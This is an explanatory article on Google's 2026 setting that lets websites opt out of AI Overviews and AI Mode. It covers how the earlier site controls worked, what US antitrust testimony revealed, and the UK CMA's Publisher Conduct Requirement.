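# Google's opt-out from AI search features and the UK rules behind it

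## What did Google announce on 28 January 2026?

Google Search handles more than 90% of general search queries in the United Kingdom, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator. For most of its history it answered queries with a ranked list of links to other people's web pages, but in the two years before 2026 Google added AI-written answers. AI Overviews are summaries on the results page, usually above the ordinary links. AI Mode is a conversational form of Search that replies with AI-written text and links. By June 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

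On 28 January 2026 Google said it was exploring a way for websites to opt out of its AI search features while still appearing in ordinary results. The opt-out is now a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes two choices, include and exclude, with include as the default. Google began testing the setting with some UK site owners on 3 June 2026, started acting on their choices on 17 June, and had made it available worldwide by 31 August. The CMA also made an opt-out a legal duty on 3 June, and most of that duty has been in force since 3 December.

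Google promised much less than this in January. How much less depends on what "opting out" of an AI answer could mean, which depends on how Google generates the answer.

### How Google makes an AI answer

Google divides ordinary search into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, a program called Googlebot finds web pages and downloads their text, images and videos. During indexing, Google analyses this content, decides which of several near-identical copies of a page to treat as the main one, and stores the result in a database called the index. During serving, Google matches a user's query against the index and ranks the matching pages, using factors such as the user's location and device.

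An AI answer starts from that same index. A language model first generates a set of related queries, a step Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for site owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds. Google runs these extra queries at the same time, and its ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages from the index for each one. A model then uses specific information from those pages to write a single response, with clickable links to pages that support it.

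*AI features and your website*, Google's documentation for site owners, says fan-out lets Google show a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic search would. For example, a page about weeding by hand can appear in response to a question that didn't mention whether to use chemicals.

Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that the summary would add something to the ordinary results, which is often not the case. AI Mode is designed to give an AI-written reply. Google may also use different models and techniques for each feature, so the same question can produce different text and links. At least before the new control arrived, both features required a page to be in the index and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet, the few lines of text under an ordinary link.

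The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the consultation document of 28 January, explains that Google uses the pages Googlebot collects for ordinary search listings, for AI features in Search, for AI services outside Search such as the Gemini assistant, and for developing the models behind them. Because Google does not use a separate crawler for AI answers, a site that blocked Googlebot to avoid them would also lose its ordinary listings.

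### One page, three uses

The CMA distinguishes three points at which Google may use a publisher's page: training, fine-tuning and grounding. It uses "publisher" to mean anyone who puts content on the web, not just news companies. Suppose a small gardening site publishes a page on clearing a lawn without chemicals, and its author recommends a hand tool after trying several over a summer. Googlebot downloads the page.

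Google first trains a Gemini model by running it over a vast amount of text and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. If the gardening page is in that text, it has a tiny influence on those numbers, mixed in with the influence of everything else written about lawns. When the finished model later produces a sentence about weeding, normally no one can trace it back to this page, and training alone gives the model no link to show.

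Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. The models behind AI Overviews derive from the Gemini family, and Google could fine-tune them on the gardening page by pairing it with a question about lawns and an example of a good summary. Google told the CMA that fine-tuning helps a model learn how to process information, not which current information to display, and so creates no substitute for the publisher's site. It is unclear how much Google fine-tunes on publishers' pages. The CMA noted that sites had no way to opt out of this within Search, but qualified the statement with "to the extent that occurs".

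Grounding happens only when somebody asks a question. A user enters the query about weeds, fan-out produces the query about avoiding chemicals, the ranking systems retrieve the gardening page from the index, and the model writes its answer from that page and a few others. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a one-page CMA summary for publishers, describes grounding as "formulating and fact checking" a response. Google told the CMA that it trains the models behind these features to closely follow the snippets and links a search returns. The gardening writer's verdict on the hand tool may therefore appear in the answer in close paraphrase, beside a link that the user may or may not follow.

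The three uses differ most clearly when a page changes. If the tool turns out to be dangerous and the author withdraws the recommendation, grounded answers can reflect the correction once Googlebot has fetched the page again, which Google says takes anywhere from several days to several months. A model that Google trained on the old version stays the same until Google retrains or replaces it.

According to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, Google generally needs a few days to process a site's opt-out from grounding, after which the site's content should disappear from the answers within one or two days, though stored copies can delay this. An opt-out from training only affects what Google does afterwards. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* do not oblige Google to remove content that is already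 in a model.

Grounding is the use of content that matters most directly to site owners who fear that people will read the AI answer instead of visiting their site. Google told the CMA that its AI features could not generate accurate, up-to-date and cited responses from a publisher's content if that publisher opted out of grounding. Many publishers also wanted control over fine-tuning, partly because they suspected that Google could rely on it if they opted out of grounding.

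### What Google committed itself to

The announcement is a short blog post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, by Ron Eden, a principal in product management at Google. Eden first describes how people's search habits are changing, then discusses a consultation the CMA had opened that day on new requirements for Google Search, including the controls Google gives websites.

Eden then listed the controls that Google already offered. The first was robots.txt, the text file in which a site tells crawlers what they may fetch. Next were the controls over image previews and Featured Snippets (excerpts that Google displays prominently in its results), which Eden noted also applied to AI Overviews. The last was Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that lets a site withhold its content from the training of Gemini models. The list could mislead readers new to the subject about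 how much control sites already had, because the snippet controls also remove text from a site's ordinary listings, and Google-Extended has no effect on AI Overviews.

Eden wrote that Google was "now exploring updates to our controls" that would let sites "specifically opt out" of Search generative AI features, meaning AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features inside Search. The word "specifically" is important because Google's documentation for site owners, in a passage still there in May, described AI as integral to how Search functions and gave that as the reason why the robots.txt rules for Googlebot were the way to control access. On that view, a site is either in Search or out of it. Eden was now treating the AI features as something a site might leave while staying in Search.

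Eden said new controls had to avoid "breaking Search" in a way that made it fragmented or confusing for users, and had to be simple and scalable for website owners.

Both conditions left Google a lot of room. Almost any opt-out will remove some sources from some answers, and Eden did not say how much removal would count as breakage. Simplicity would help many site owners, but it also favours one switch for a whole site over finer choices. That same day, the CMA proposed letting publishers withhold a single directory or page. In its formal response to the consultation, Google objected that page-level controls would require constant re-crawling and could lead to a fragmented and inconsistent experience for users, which is close to Eden's own wording. Google later confirmed that it could build these controls, given nine months. The CMA's final decision of June, also titled *Publisher Conduct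 Requirement* (2026), records both the objection and the confirmation.

Eden gave no date or technical design for the opt-out. Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* pointed out that much would depend on the design, since a new robots directive and a switch in Search Console would suit different publishers. The post was prompted by a British consultation, but Eden did not say where the opt-out would apply, so site owners outside the UK could not tell whether to expect it. Eden also did not distinguish grounding from fine-tuning, which left the meaning of "opt out" unclear.

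Google had already told the regulator more about one of these points than it told the public. According to the CMA's consultation document, Google had said it would be technically feasible to let publishers opt out of grounding in Search's AI features, the central piece of what Eden wrote that Google was "exploring". That did not mean Google planned to build it, and the work may well have been large. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, recalled in June that Google had called it a huge engineering project.

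### From "exploring" to "developing"

The consultation closed on 25 February. On 18 March the CMA published the responses (case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*), and Google (2026) summarised its own in a blog post. Most of the post concerned the ranking of results and the choice of a default search engine. Near the end, Google mentioned the opt-out, using a different verb this time: "We are developing further updates to our controls".

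Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026) put the new verb in quotation marks, and Reuters' *Google developing options to allow AI opt-out in search* (2026) presented the move as an attempt to address the regulator's concerns about Google's dominance. One verb is weak evidence that the change was real, and the March post was no more specific about a date or design than Eden's. The CMA's final decision is better evidence. It cites the March post, without mentioning Eden's, when it recounts that Google had announced an opt-out. It also says that the CMA discussed the plans with Google while working through the consultation responses, so Google had plans to discuss by spring.

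Most of what Eden had left open was settled on 3 June. Google announced the test of the Search Console control and said it would start with a subset of UK site owners and then go global. It also said that a site that opts out gets no traffic or impressions from the AI features, because its links disappear from them along with its text. (An impression is one showing of a link or content to a user.) Google said it would not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. On the same day, the CMA imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement, its binding rule on how Google may use publishers' content in generative AI.

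Google's three public statements about the opt-out, in January, March and June, each came out on the same day as a regulatory step by the CMA. The timing suggests that Google was following the CMA's schedule, though Google credits feedback from publishers and creators as well as its talks with regulators, and it might have built something similar anyway.

The main dates are below. The last two are calculated from the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which set periods of six and nine months from 3 June.

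- 28 January 2026: the CMA opened its consultation, and Google said it was "exploring" an opt-out.
- 18 March 2026: the CMA published the responses, and Google said it was "developing" the opt-out.
- 3 June 2026: the CMA imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement, and Google began testing the Search Console control in the UK.
- 31 August 2026: by this date the control was available worldwide.
- 3 December 2026: the requirement came into force, except for the part on single pages.
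- 3 March 2027: Google must let publishers withhold single pages from grounding in Search.

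## Why could a site not leave AI Overviews and stay in ordinary results?

Before June 2026, a site owner could add a tag to keep a page's text out of AI Overviews while leaving its link in the ordinary results. But the tag also removed the lines of text under the link, which searchers use to judge whether a page is worth opening. Google offered no setting that kept those lines in the ordinary results and the page's text out of AI Overviews.

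### The settings before June 2026

Site owners could leave instructions for Google in two places. One is the site's robots.txt file, which Googlebot reads before it fetches any pages. The other is in the pages themselves or in information sent with them, so Googlebot has to fetch a page to find those instructions.

The most sweeping way to opt out was to block Googlebot in robots.txt. Google executive Nick Fox said in a deposition that a publisher who does this leaves Google's whole search index, according to a court filing by the US Department of Justice (2025). The filing also cites a witness from OpenAI, a Google competitor, who called this "economically prohibitive" for most sites because Google sends them most of their traffic.

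The noindex tag keeps a single page out of both Google's results and its AI answers, because Google can't use a page outside its index to support an AI answer. The tag doesn't work if robots.txt also blocks the page, since Googlebot never fetches the page and so never reads the tag.

The nosnippet tag came closest to an opt-out from AI answers. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* says that Google will show no text snippet or video preview for a page with this tag, though it may show a static thumbnail. Google also won't use the page's content as a "direct input" for AI Overviews or AI Mode. The page can still rank, but it can't appear as a supporting link in an AI answer because Google requires pages linked there to be eligible for a snippet.

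It is hard to estimate how much traffic a site loses without a preview. *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping as price of appearing* (Tobitt, 2025), an article on the trade site Press Gazette, recounts an experiment that Google described in 2019. News publishers' traffic from Google fell by 45% when Google showed their results with only a title, an address and video thumbnails, which is roughly what nosnippet leaves. Google published the figure while criticising legislation meant to support journalism, so it had a reason to stress the loss. The experiment also seems to have removed previews from news publishers generally, and a single site might lose more if its competitors kept theirs.

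The max-snippet setting lets a site owner limit the number of characters in a page's preview. A value of 0 is the same as nosnippet, and -1 leaves the length to Google. The same limit applies to how much of the page Google may use as a direct input for an AI answer, so an owner can't choose a long preview and a short AI input.

The data-nosnippet attribute marks part of a page, such as one paragraph, that Google should leave out of snippets. Google's specification for the attribute does not repeat the promise about direct input, but Google's guide to AI features lists it among the relevant controls. Tobitt reports that in November 2024 Google recommended the attribute to publishers who wanted to keep content out of AI Overviews.

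Google-Extended is a robots.txt setting that controls how Google may use a page, which its existing crawlers still fetch. It covers the Gemini app, Vertex AI (Google's service for developers building on its models) and future generations of the models behind both. Google says the setting does not affect whether a site appears in Search or how it ranks.

| Control | Ordinary ranking | Text preview | AI Overviews | Gemini training |
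|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Lost | Lost | Out | Googlebot collects no new copies |
| noindex | Lost for that page | Lost for that page | Out | Not documented |
| nosnippet | Kept | Lost | Out | No documented effect |
| max-snippet | Kept | Cut to the chosen length | Input cut to the same length | No documented effect |
| data-nosnippet | Kept | Marked text left out | Marked text left out, going by Google's advice | No documented effect |
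| Google-Extended | Kept | Kept | No effect | Withheld from future models |

### A recipe site tries each one

Some recipe sites earn their money from advertising beside the recipes. The owner of such a site wants people to find a lentil soup through Google and then visit for the quantities and method. If an AI Overview gives both, many people have no reason to visit.

A recipe site could keep its soup recipe out of AI Overviews by blocking Googlebot, but this would remove every recipe on the site from Google's results. Adding noindex to the soup page would remove only that page, but it would still disappear from ordinary results as well as AI Overviews.

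The owner removes both restrictions and tries Google-Extended instead. The soup recipe's link and preview return to the search results, and Google won't use the recipe to train future Gemini models. But an AI Overview can still list the quantities, because it uses the page from the Search index, where Google-Extended doesn't apply.

A site owner could also use nosnippet, which stops Google from using the page's text as a direct input for AI answers. That achieves most of what the owner wanted, but the page's ordinary search result also loses its description, leaving the link with its title and perhaps a photograph.

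Recipe sites have a further complication, because many of them repeat the ingredients, cooking time and steps in structured data, a machine-readable version of the content embedded in the page. Google's tags mostly don't restrict this version, so the soup can still appear in the recipe carousel, a row of recipes in Google's results. But this may also leave a gap in the owner's control over AI Overviews. The max-snippet limit on AI input doesn't apply to structured data, and the specification doesn't make clear whether an AI Overview could take the quantities from the structured data of a nosnippet page. The owner could delete the quantities from the structured data, but the soup might then lose its place in the carousel.

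The owner could shorten the preview by setting max-snippet to 60 characters. That is enough for "A thick red lentil soup with cumin, ready in half an hour.", which reveals little about how to make the soup, but Google might pick a different 60 characters. It is also unclear how short a preview must be to keep a page out of an AI answer altogether. For Featured Snippets, Google (2019) gave no exact length, explaining that the minimum varies by language, and recommended nosnippet to anyone who wanted a guarantee.

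The owner's last option is to wrap the ingredients and method in data-nosnippet and leave the introduction unmarked. This may be the best compromise for this site. Searchers still see a description, and Google should leave out the ingredients and method. But the introduction can still appear in an AI answer, and perhaps structured data can too, because it stays usable for search results even inside a marked section. The owner also has to close the tag on the marked section, or everything after it will be hidden too.

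An owner who wanted to keep the page's text out of AI answers would have needed nosnippet, plus Google-Extended to cover the Gemini app and future Gemini models. Using nosnippet would also have removed the page's preview from ordinary results. Even with both controls in place, Google could still train Search's own models on the page, as its witnesses described in court in 2025.

### Why Google-Extended stopped short of Search

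Publishers found the Google-Extended setting confusing, and Google revised its explanation more than once. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal reported that when Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, it added a sentence, "based on publisher feedback", saying that the setting didn't affect Search. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation records another clarification in April 2025, also after publisher feedback, and a separate page about the setting on 24 November 2026. According to Google's guidance on AI Overviews, quoted by Search Engine Journal, site owners can't use Google-Extended to manage how their content appears in Search.

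The scope of Google's controls matched the company's own organisation. Google-Extended applied to the Gemini models trained by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and to some products built on them. AI Overviews belonged to Search and drew on its index, and Google treated them as another way to present search results. A site that let Google index a page and show a snippet of it had therefore given Google all the permission it needed to use the page in an AI Overview.

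Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, confirmed in a US antitrust case that Google's Search organisation could train a Gemini model on data that publishers had opted out of training. He testified on 2 May 2025, during a three-week trial in Washington. Judge Amit Mehta held the trial to decide on remedies after ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised online search. Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports that Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Department of Justice, asked Collins whether Search could do this once it had the model. "Correct — for use in search," he replied.

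So DeepMind would train a Gemini model without the recipe site's pages and give it to Search, which could train its own version on those pages. According to the US Department of Justice, Collins said Search's training could include further pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

The government's lawyers describe testimony about fine-tuning from Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, in two different ways. In one paragraph of the filing, they cite it for the statement that Search "continues to use" opted-out content to fine-tune its models. Three paragraphs later, they cite nearly the same lines for the weaker statement that Search can train on that content. The filing is one side's account of the evidence, so the weaker version is safer to rely on.

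Aguilar also showed Collins a Google document from August 2024 about Search and the third generation of Gemini. It described a text collection of 160 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Google had removed 80 billion of them by filtering out material from publishers who had opted out. Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed half the tokens, and Collins confirmed that they had.

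The opt-out therefore had a large effect inside DeepMind, on material that Search remained free to use. This doesn't mean that half of all publishers had opted out, since a few large sites can account for a lot of text. It also doesn't establish that Search trained on the missing 80 billion tokens, and Collins did not know how much additional data Search had access to.

There was little dispute about the facts on AI Overviews. Reid confirmed that a site using Google-Extended would stay in the index and could still appear in an AI Overview. Google's Phiroze Parakh said in a deposition that a publisher who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews would need at least the nosnippet tag.

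### Was it a technical limit or a choice?

Google has long maintained that AI is integral to Search. The claim has some merit, because Google has used AI models to find and rank pages for years, and nobody could sensibly ask to be ranked without them. But publishers who objected to AI Overviews were objecting to how Google used their text after it had ranked the page.

Reid gave a more specific argument at the trial on 6 May, in response to the Department of Justice's proposal to let publishers opt out model by model and product by product, without penalty. Reid said that one results page can contain several AI features, and that Google does not build a separate model for each. If a publisher could choose one feature and refuse another, Reid said, "every single feature on the page needs a different model", according to NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*,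 a syndicated Bloomberg report. Reid said that this would require a large investment in chips and make it harder to give fast answers.

This objection is serious in the case of training. Once Google has trained a model on a recipe, any influence the recipe had carries over to every feature that runs on the model. Google can't remove that influence from AI Overviews alone.

Grounding is different, because the model receives the page only when somebody asks a question. Google can leave the page out when the model writes an AI Overview, without changing the model. The nosnippet tag already did this, but it also removed the site's preview. Reid's argument doesn't explain why a site had to lose its preview to stay out of AI Overviews.

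Reid accepted a limited opt-out even for training. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes Reid's testimony that "That's fine" if a publisher asks Google to leave a page out of a model that Google is only starting to build. The government was not asking Google to remove pages from finished models.

Another technical difficulty affects AI companies generally. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the design of the internet, describes it in a workshop report that the RFC Editor published in April 2026. Sites state their preferences when a crawler visits, but a company may use the crawled copy for several purposes, some of which arise only later, when a model is generating an answer.

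Google already had controls that separated some uses of a page from others. Google-Extended let a site withhold a page from Gemini training and keep it in the Search index. With nosnippet, a site could keep a page's text out of AI answers and still have the page ranked, but it also lost the text preview in ordinary results. Keeping the preview while withholding the text from AI answers would have required Google to draw a new distinction between those two uses, but not to build a new crawler or model.

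PPC Land (2026) reports that when a Google executive spoke of a "huge engineering project" in February 2026, the hard part was blocking pages from AI Overviews and AI Mode while leaving them indexed and ranked normally. At Google's scale, that may well be a huge project. But this is an argument about how much work the setting would take, and Google had been considering such a setting almost two years earlier.

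The evidence for that is a set of internal slides, Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), which the Department of Justice used as an exhibit. SGE stands for Search Generative Experience, the earlier name for what became AI Overviews. Chetna Bindra, a product manager at Google Search, wrote the slides, and the exhibit carries the date 12 April 2024, about a month before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. They set out six options:

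- Change nothing, and let dissatisfied publishers leave the index.
- Add no new setting, but explain publicly that nosnippet limits more than the display of text.
- Let publishers exclude sections of a page from indexing, training and display.
- Let publishers leave features that answer a query directly, while keeping their snippets and ranking.
- Let publishers opt out of being displayed in SGE, while Google continued to train on their content.
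- Let publishers opt out of grounding in SGE.

According to Tobitt, the slides described changing nothing as "likely unstable" and the grounding opt-out as a "hard red line". Bloomberg's report uses "hard red line" more broadly, to mean a refusal to let publishers appear in Search without also supplying content to its AI features.

The recommendation was to explain nosnippet better and add nothing new. Bindra's slides called this a "holding position" and summed it up as "do what we say, say what we do, but carefully". Under the recommendation, Google would update its documentation without a public announcement. The update would make clear that nosnippet covered more than display, but would not say that the tag opted a site out of training, because Google didn't want to discuss the difference between training Gemini and training SGE.

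The slides also advised against saying that nosnippet opted a site out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization", though a note added that there might be some flexibility on this after the meeting. The slide doesn't explain who would make the money. One plausible reading is that AI companies had begun to pay publishers for access to current content, and that a clear right to refuse grounding would have given publishers something to sell to Google. In any case, this reason is commercial, unlike the technical ones. According to Bloomberg, the document also concluded that giving publishers a choice would make it too complicated to train AI models in Search.

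Google told Bloomberg that the document was an "early-stage list of options" that did not reflect feasibility or actual decisions. The first part is fair, since the slides describe six possibilities in a line or two each, too little for an engineering plan, and "holding position" suggests that the matter was still open. The claim about decisions is less convincing. Google launched AI Overviews without a separate opt-out, and by November 2024 it was telling publishers to use nosnippet, much as the slides had recommended. According to the government's filing, Reid agreed under questioning about the document that Google had considered how finely publishers should be able to opt out and had kept the existing arrangement.

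Google now states in its specification that nosnippet keeps a page's content from being a direct input for AI Overviews. This is more than the slides advised it to say, and it is close to a plain description of an opt-out from grounding.

Nosnippet was a real control, and some sites could accept its drawbacks, so Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online creators, went too far when he said that Google had picked the option that gave publishers no controls at all. But the document, which he called "a little bit damning", makes it hard to describe the missing opt-out as purely technical. Google had identified ways to separate AI answers from ordinary results and preferred to keep them together, for reasons that included money as well as complexity. The control that Google began testing in June 2026 lets a site refuse both display and grounding in Search's AI features, so it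 includes the option that the slides had marked as a red line.

The US court did not order that change. Mehta's remedies ruling of September 2025 left out the publisher opt-out the government had asked for, although Digiday reported that the judge acknowledged publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place".

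## What power does the UK regulator have over Google, and what did it propose?

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write rules for a single large digital firm because of the firm's position in a market, without first finding that the firm has broken the law. In the US case, Judge Mehta considered remedies only after making such a finding against Google. On 28 January 2026, the CMA proposed its first four sets of rules of this kind, all for Google Search. One was a draft of the publisher opt-out.

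### How the CMA can impose a rule

The CMA first has to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS). Only firms with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide are eligible, and a designation covers only one kind of digital business. The CMA must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that business and a position of strategic significance.

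The CMA opened its investigation of Google Search on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), which introduces the January consultation, gives the main reasons. Google's share of UK searches on traditional search engines had been above 90% for at least 15 years. The CMA considered AI assistants separately and called some of them an emerging threat, but thought it very uncertain whether they would ever put serious pressure on Google.

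The CMA expected Google's strength to last at least five more years, partly because Google controls Chrome and Android and pays Apple large sums for default positions on its devices. Google's position was strategically significant because many kinds of businesses reach their customers through it. More than 200,000 UK firms together spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year (CMA, 2025).

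The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI. The draft publisher rule still applied to the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI because it covered how Google uses pages it collects for search.

Designation alone does not oblige Google to change anything. For that, the CMA has to impose a conduct requirement, a binding rule on how the firm behaves in the designated business. Each requirement must serve at least one of the Act's three objectives:

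- Fair dealing: the firm treats users fairly, and they can deal with it on reasonable terms.
- Open choices: users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other firms.
- Trust and transparency: users have the information they need to understand a service and decide whether and how to use it.

The Act defines users broadly enough to include a newspaper whose pages appear in Google's results. The CMA based the publisher rule on fair dealing and on trust and transparency.

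The Act also lists the only types of rule that the CMA may impose, such as requiring a firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms or forbidding it from using data unfairly. The CMA based the opt-out on its power to stop a firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another. In effect, it treated AI answers as a second product that publishers had to accept if they wanted ordinary search listings.

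A requirement must also be proportionate. It has to achieve its aim, be no more burdensome than the aim requires, and not cause disadvantages that are out of proportion to the aim. If several rules would work equally well, the CMA must choose the least burdensome, which is why it provisionally decided against making Google use a separate crawler for AI. The CMA has to consider the likely benefits to consumers and consult the public before it imposes a requirement, and it can later change or withdraw one.

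If Google breaches a requirement without a reasonable excuse, the Act allows the CMA to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA can also order Google to stop the breach.

### The January package

The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) presented the four proposals as a way to support growth and get fairer outcomes for publishers, consumers and other businesses. The publisher rule was the first to become binding, on 3 June.

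The CMA proposed the fair ranking rule in response to businesses that distrusted Google's rankings and complained of too little warning before changes. The rule requires Google to rank unpaid results, including those in AI Overviews, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, to give notice of significant changes and to deal with complaints. Google objected in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) that the CMA had found no evidence of unfair ranking, only a perception of it among a few publishers. The CMA imposed the rule on 17 June and gave Google six months, until 17 December 2026, to comply.

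Data portability was less contentious, and Google had supported the idea in its response. Google already voluntarily let people in the UK send their search data to other companies, for example to receive personalised offers. On 17 June, the CMA made this a legal duty and gave Google three months to comply.

In its user choice proposal, the CMA wanted Google to show screens on which people choose a search engine, and to make switching easier afterwards. Google calculated that one user could see at least six pop-ups in the first two weeks. The CMA began consulting on a revised version on 23 September. When it published the responses on 26 October, it was still analysing them and had not announced a decision, according to its consultation page, also titled *Google's general search services* (2026).

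### What the draft publisher rule would require

The CMA wanted to address three harms, the first of which was publishers' lack of choice. In data from 13 news and press publishers, Google Search and Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles) supplied 37% of traffic, more than all other outside sources combined. Publishers therefore had to let Google collect their pages, and Google could use those pages in AI answers in a way its competitors could not match.

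The second harm was a lack of information. Google did not tell publishers how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews. Its terms of service also barred them from finding out by scraping, which means using a program to collect the results automatically.

The third concerned attribution, or how Google credits and links to its sources. Readers need links to check an AI answer, and publishers depend on them for visits and recognition. The CMA accepted that Google had improved its attribution, but thought Google had too little incentive to keep improving it while publishers could not withdraw their pages.

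The draft would give publishers two controls. The first would let them withhold their pages from both training and grounding outside Search. The CMA expected Google to provide this by keeping Google-Extended and explaining it better. The second control would be new, and would let publishers withhold a whole directory or a single page from grounding, but not training, inside Search. A publisher could leave most of its site in AI Overviews but take out a subscribers' article, or a page where a mistaken summary would do particular damage.

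The draft protected any site available to people in the UK using Google Search, so a French newspaper with British readers would qualify.

The CMA also tried to stop Google from putting sites at a disadvantage for opting out. Google could not keep or add a ranking signal meant to rank those sites lower. It also had to show their pages in ordinary results as before, including the text preview that a site loses with nosnippet. Google could not pay another company to crawl a site that had opted out, but it could still use open-source datasets containing the same pages if they had been obtained legally.

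Google told the CMA that leaving AI Overviews would give a site fewer chances to attract clicks, which might affect its traffic. The CMA accepted that Google might not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking, so the protection on ranking was limited. This could lead to disputes, because a publisher whose site fell in the results would find it hard to tell whether the cause was indirect or deliberate.

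The CMA also wanted the controls to apply to new products, so it asked Google to define their scope by what a service does. They would cover any service that answers users' queries with a substantial amount of AI-generated material drawn from publishers' content. Google supported this approach but complained that the CMA contradicted itself by also asking for a list of the products each control covered. The complaint is not very convincing, since Google could publish both a general definition and a list of current examples.

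The CMA put much of this detail, including the page-level control, in its interpretative notes rather than in the rule. Google could depart from the notes if it showed that its approach still complied with the rule.

### What the draft left out

The draft gave publishers no control over fine-tuning inside Search. Google had argued that fine-tuning creates no substitute for a publisher's site, and that an opt-out could hurt the publishers who used it. Google uses fine-tuned models to interpret queries and rank pages as well as to write answers, so a model that had not been trained on a site's pages might assess them less accurately and rank them lower. Google said that to avoid this, it would probably have to maintain duplicate models for ranking and for writing answers.

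The ranking argument is plausible if the same models do both jobs. But outsiders can't easily test it, and the CMA removed part of Google's explanation from the published document.

The CMA provisionally decided that control over grounding was enough, because answers in Search closely follow the pages that Google retrieves for them. This addresses publishers' fear of losing visits to a summary of their own page better than it addresses the CMA's concern about competition. In the same document, the CMA says that training on publishers' content makes it cheaper for Google to develop its Search products than it would be for competitors. An opt-out from grounding leaves most of that advantage in place. The draft also left Google free to train Search's own models on pages that a publisher had withheld from Gemini.

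The draft also did not require Google to pay for content. The CMA described the opt-out as an important precondition for dealing with publishers' wider difficulties in negotiating reasonable terms. Being able to refuse would give publishers some bargaining power, but the CMA left them and Google to negotiate the terms.

### Data and attribution

Google said the new grounding control and a clearer Google-Extended were achievable, and acknowledged that publishers might find them useful. It objected much more strongly to the terms on data and attribution.

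At the time, Search Console combined AI features and ordinary results in its figures for clicks, impressions and click-through rate. If a site appeared in 10,000 AI Overviews in a month and got 50 clicks from them, its owner could see neither number. The draft would make Google report figures for AI features separately from ordinary results, but with all AI features combined. Several publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA did not require this because it was unclear what publishers could do with the extra detail.

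The CMA also wanted publishers to have a way to judge the quality of these clicks, for example by how often the visitors subscribe. Google had claimed that AI Overviews sent sites higher-quality visits, but publishers said they had no accurate way to check. The CMA suggested that Google could either supply a measure of quality or mark the visits that came from an AI feature, so publishers could measure it themselves.

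Google replied that the CMA had cited only five publishers' responses on this point, and inferred that the vast majority already had the tools they needed. But a publisher that did not raise the problem may still have it. Google also said publishers could use their own analytics with Search Console. Those tools can show what visitors do on a site, but they can't show which Google visitors came from AI Overviews unless Google identifies them.

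Google had a better case against a broader duty to explain how it uses content in training and grounding. It said the duty went beyond what publishers needed to use the controls, and could force it to reveal trade secrets while its rivals faced no such obligation. Google also argued that the CMA was acting before the government had decided how much AI developers should disclose.

The draft required Google to take "reasonable steps" to credit sources accurately. If a page contributed significantly to an answer, Google had to give users a clear way to reach it. The CMA would also consider design, users' experience and the diversity of sources when judging compliance. Google would have to explain how it chose which sources to credit, and publish measures of how accurate its AI answers were.

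Google objected that it would be hard to decide which contributions were significant. If someone asked for the population of London, it said, its systems might retrieve pages about both the British city and the Canadian one, then discard the Canadian pages. Google argued that the draft would push it to link to the discarded pages to be safe. This seems a poor example, because a page the model discards has hardly made a significant contribution. Answers that combine small pieces of many pages would be harder to judge.

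Google also said that the opt-out would give it a strong incentive to credit publishers well, since dissatisfied publishers could leave. The CMA expected the same effect but doubted it would be enough. Leaving AI features might still harm a site, particularly if those features became more central to Search, and Google would then have less reason to worry about unhappy publishers leaving.

The CMA also proposed that an independent auditor test whether withheld pages still appeared in AI answers. Google called outside testing unnecessary because publishers could run queries about their own content and check the results. That would catch some failures, but a page's absence from a few answers would not prove that the control worked, because AI answers to the same query vary a lot, as the CMA noted when discussing complaints.

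### Did the benefits justify the costs?

The CMA estimated some of the benefits in money and called the result illustrative. It first estimated publishers' digital revenue in two ways. For the first, it took £1.7 billion a year from open display advertising, a common form of website advertising, and assumed that publishers earned about as much again from subscriptions and other sources, for a total of around £3.5 billion. For the second, it scaled up news publishers' revenue on the basis that news accounts for about 13% of the relevant time people spend online, which gave up to £9 billion. The CMA then assumed that the rule would support 0.2% of publishers' digital revenue.

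It made a similar calculation for consumers. An academic study had estimated that online content was worth between £33 billion and £121 billion a year to people in the UK, beyond what they paid for it. The CMA kept about 29% of this, the share of online time that people spend outside the 12 largest platforms. It then adjusted for inflation and again took 0.2%. These are the yearly results, after discounting benefits that arrive later:

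| Benefit | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for publishers | £6 million | £17 million |
| Value to consumers | £26 million | £94 million |
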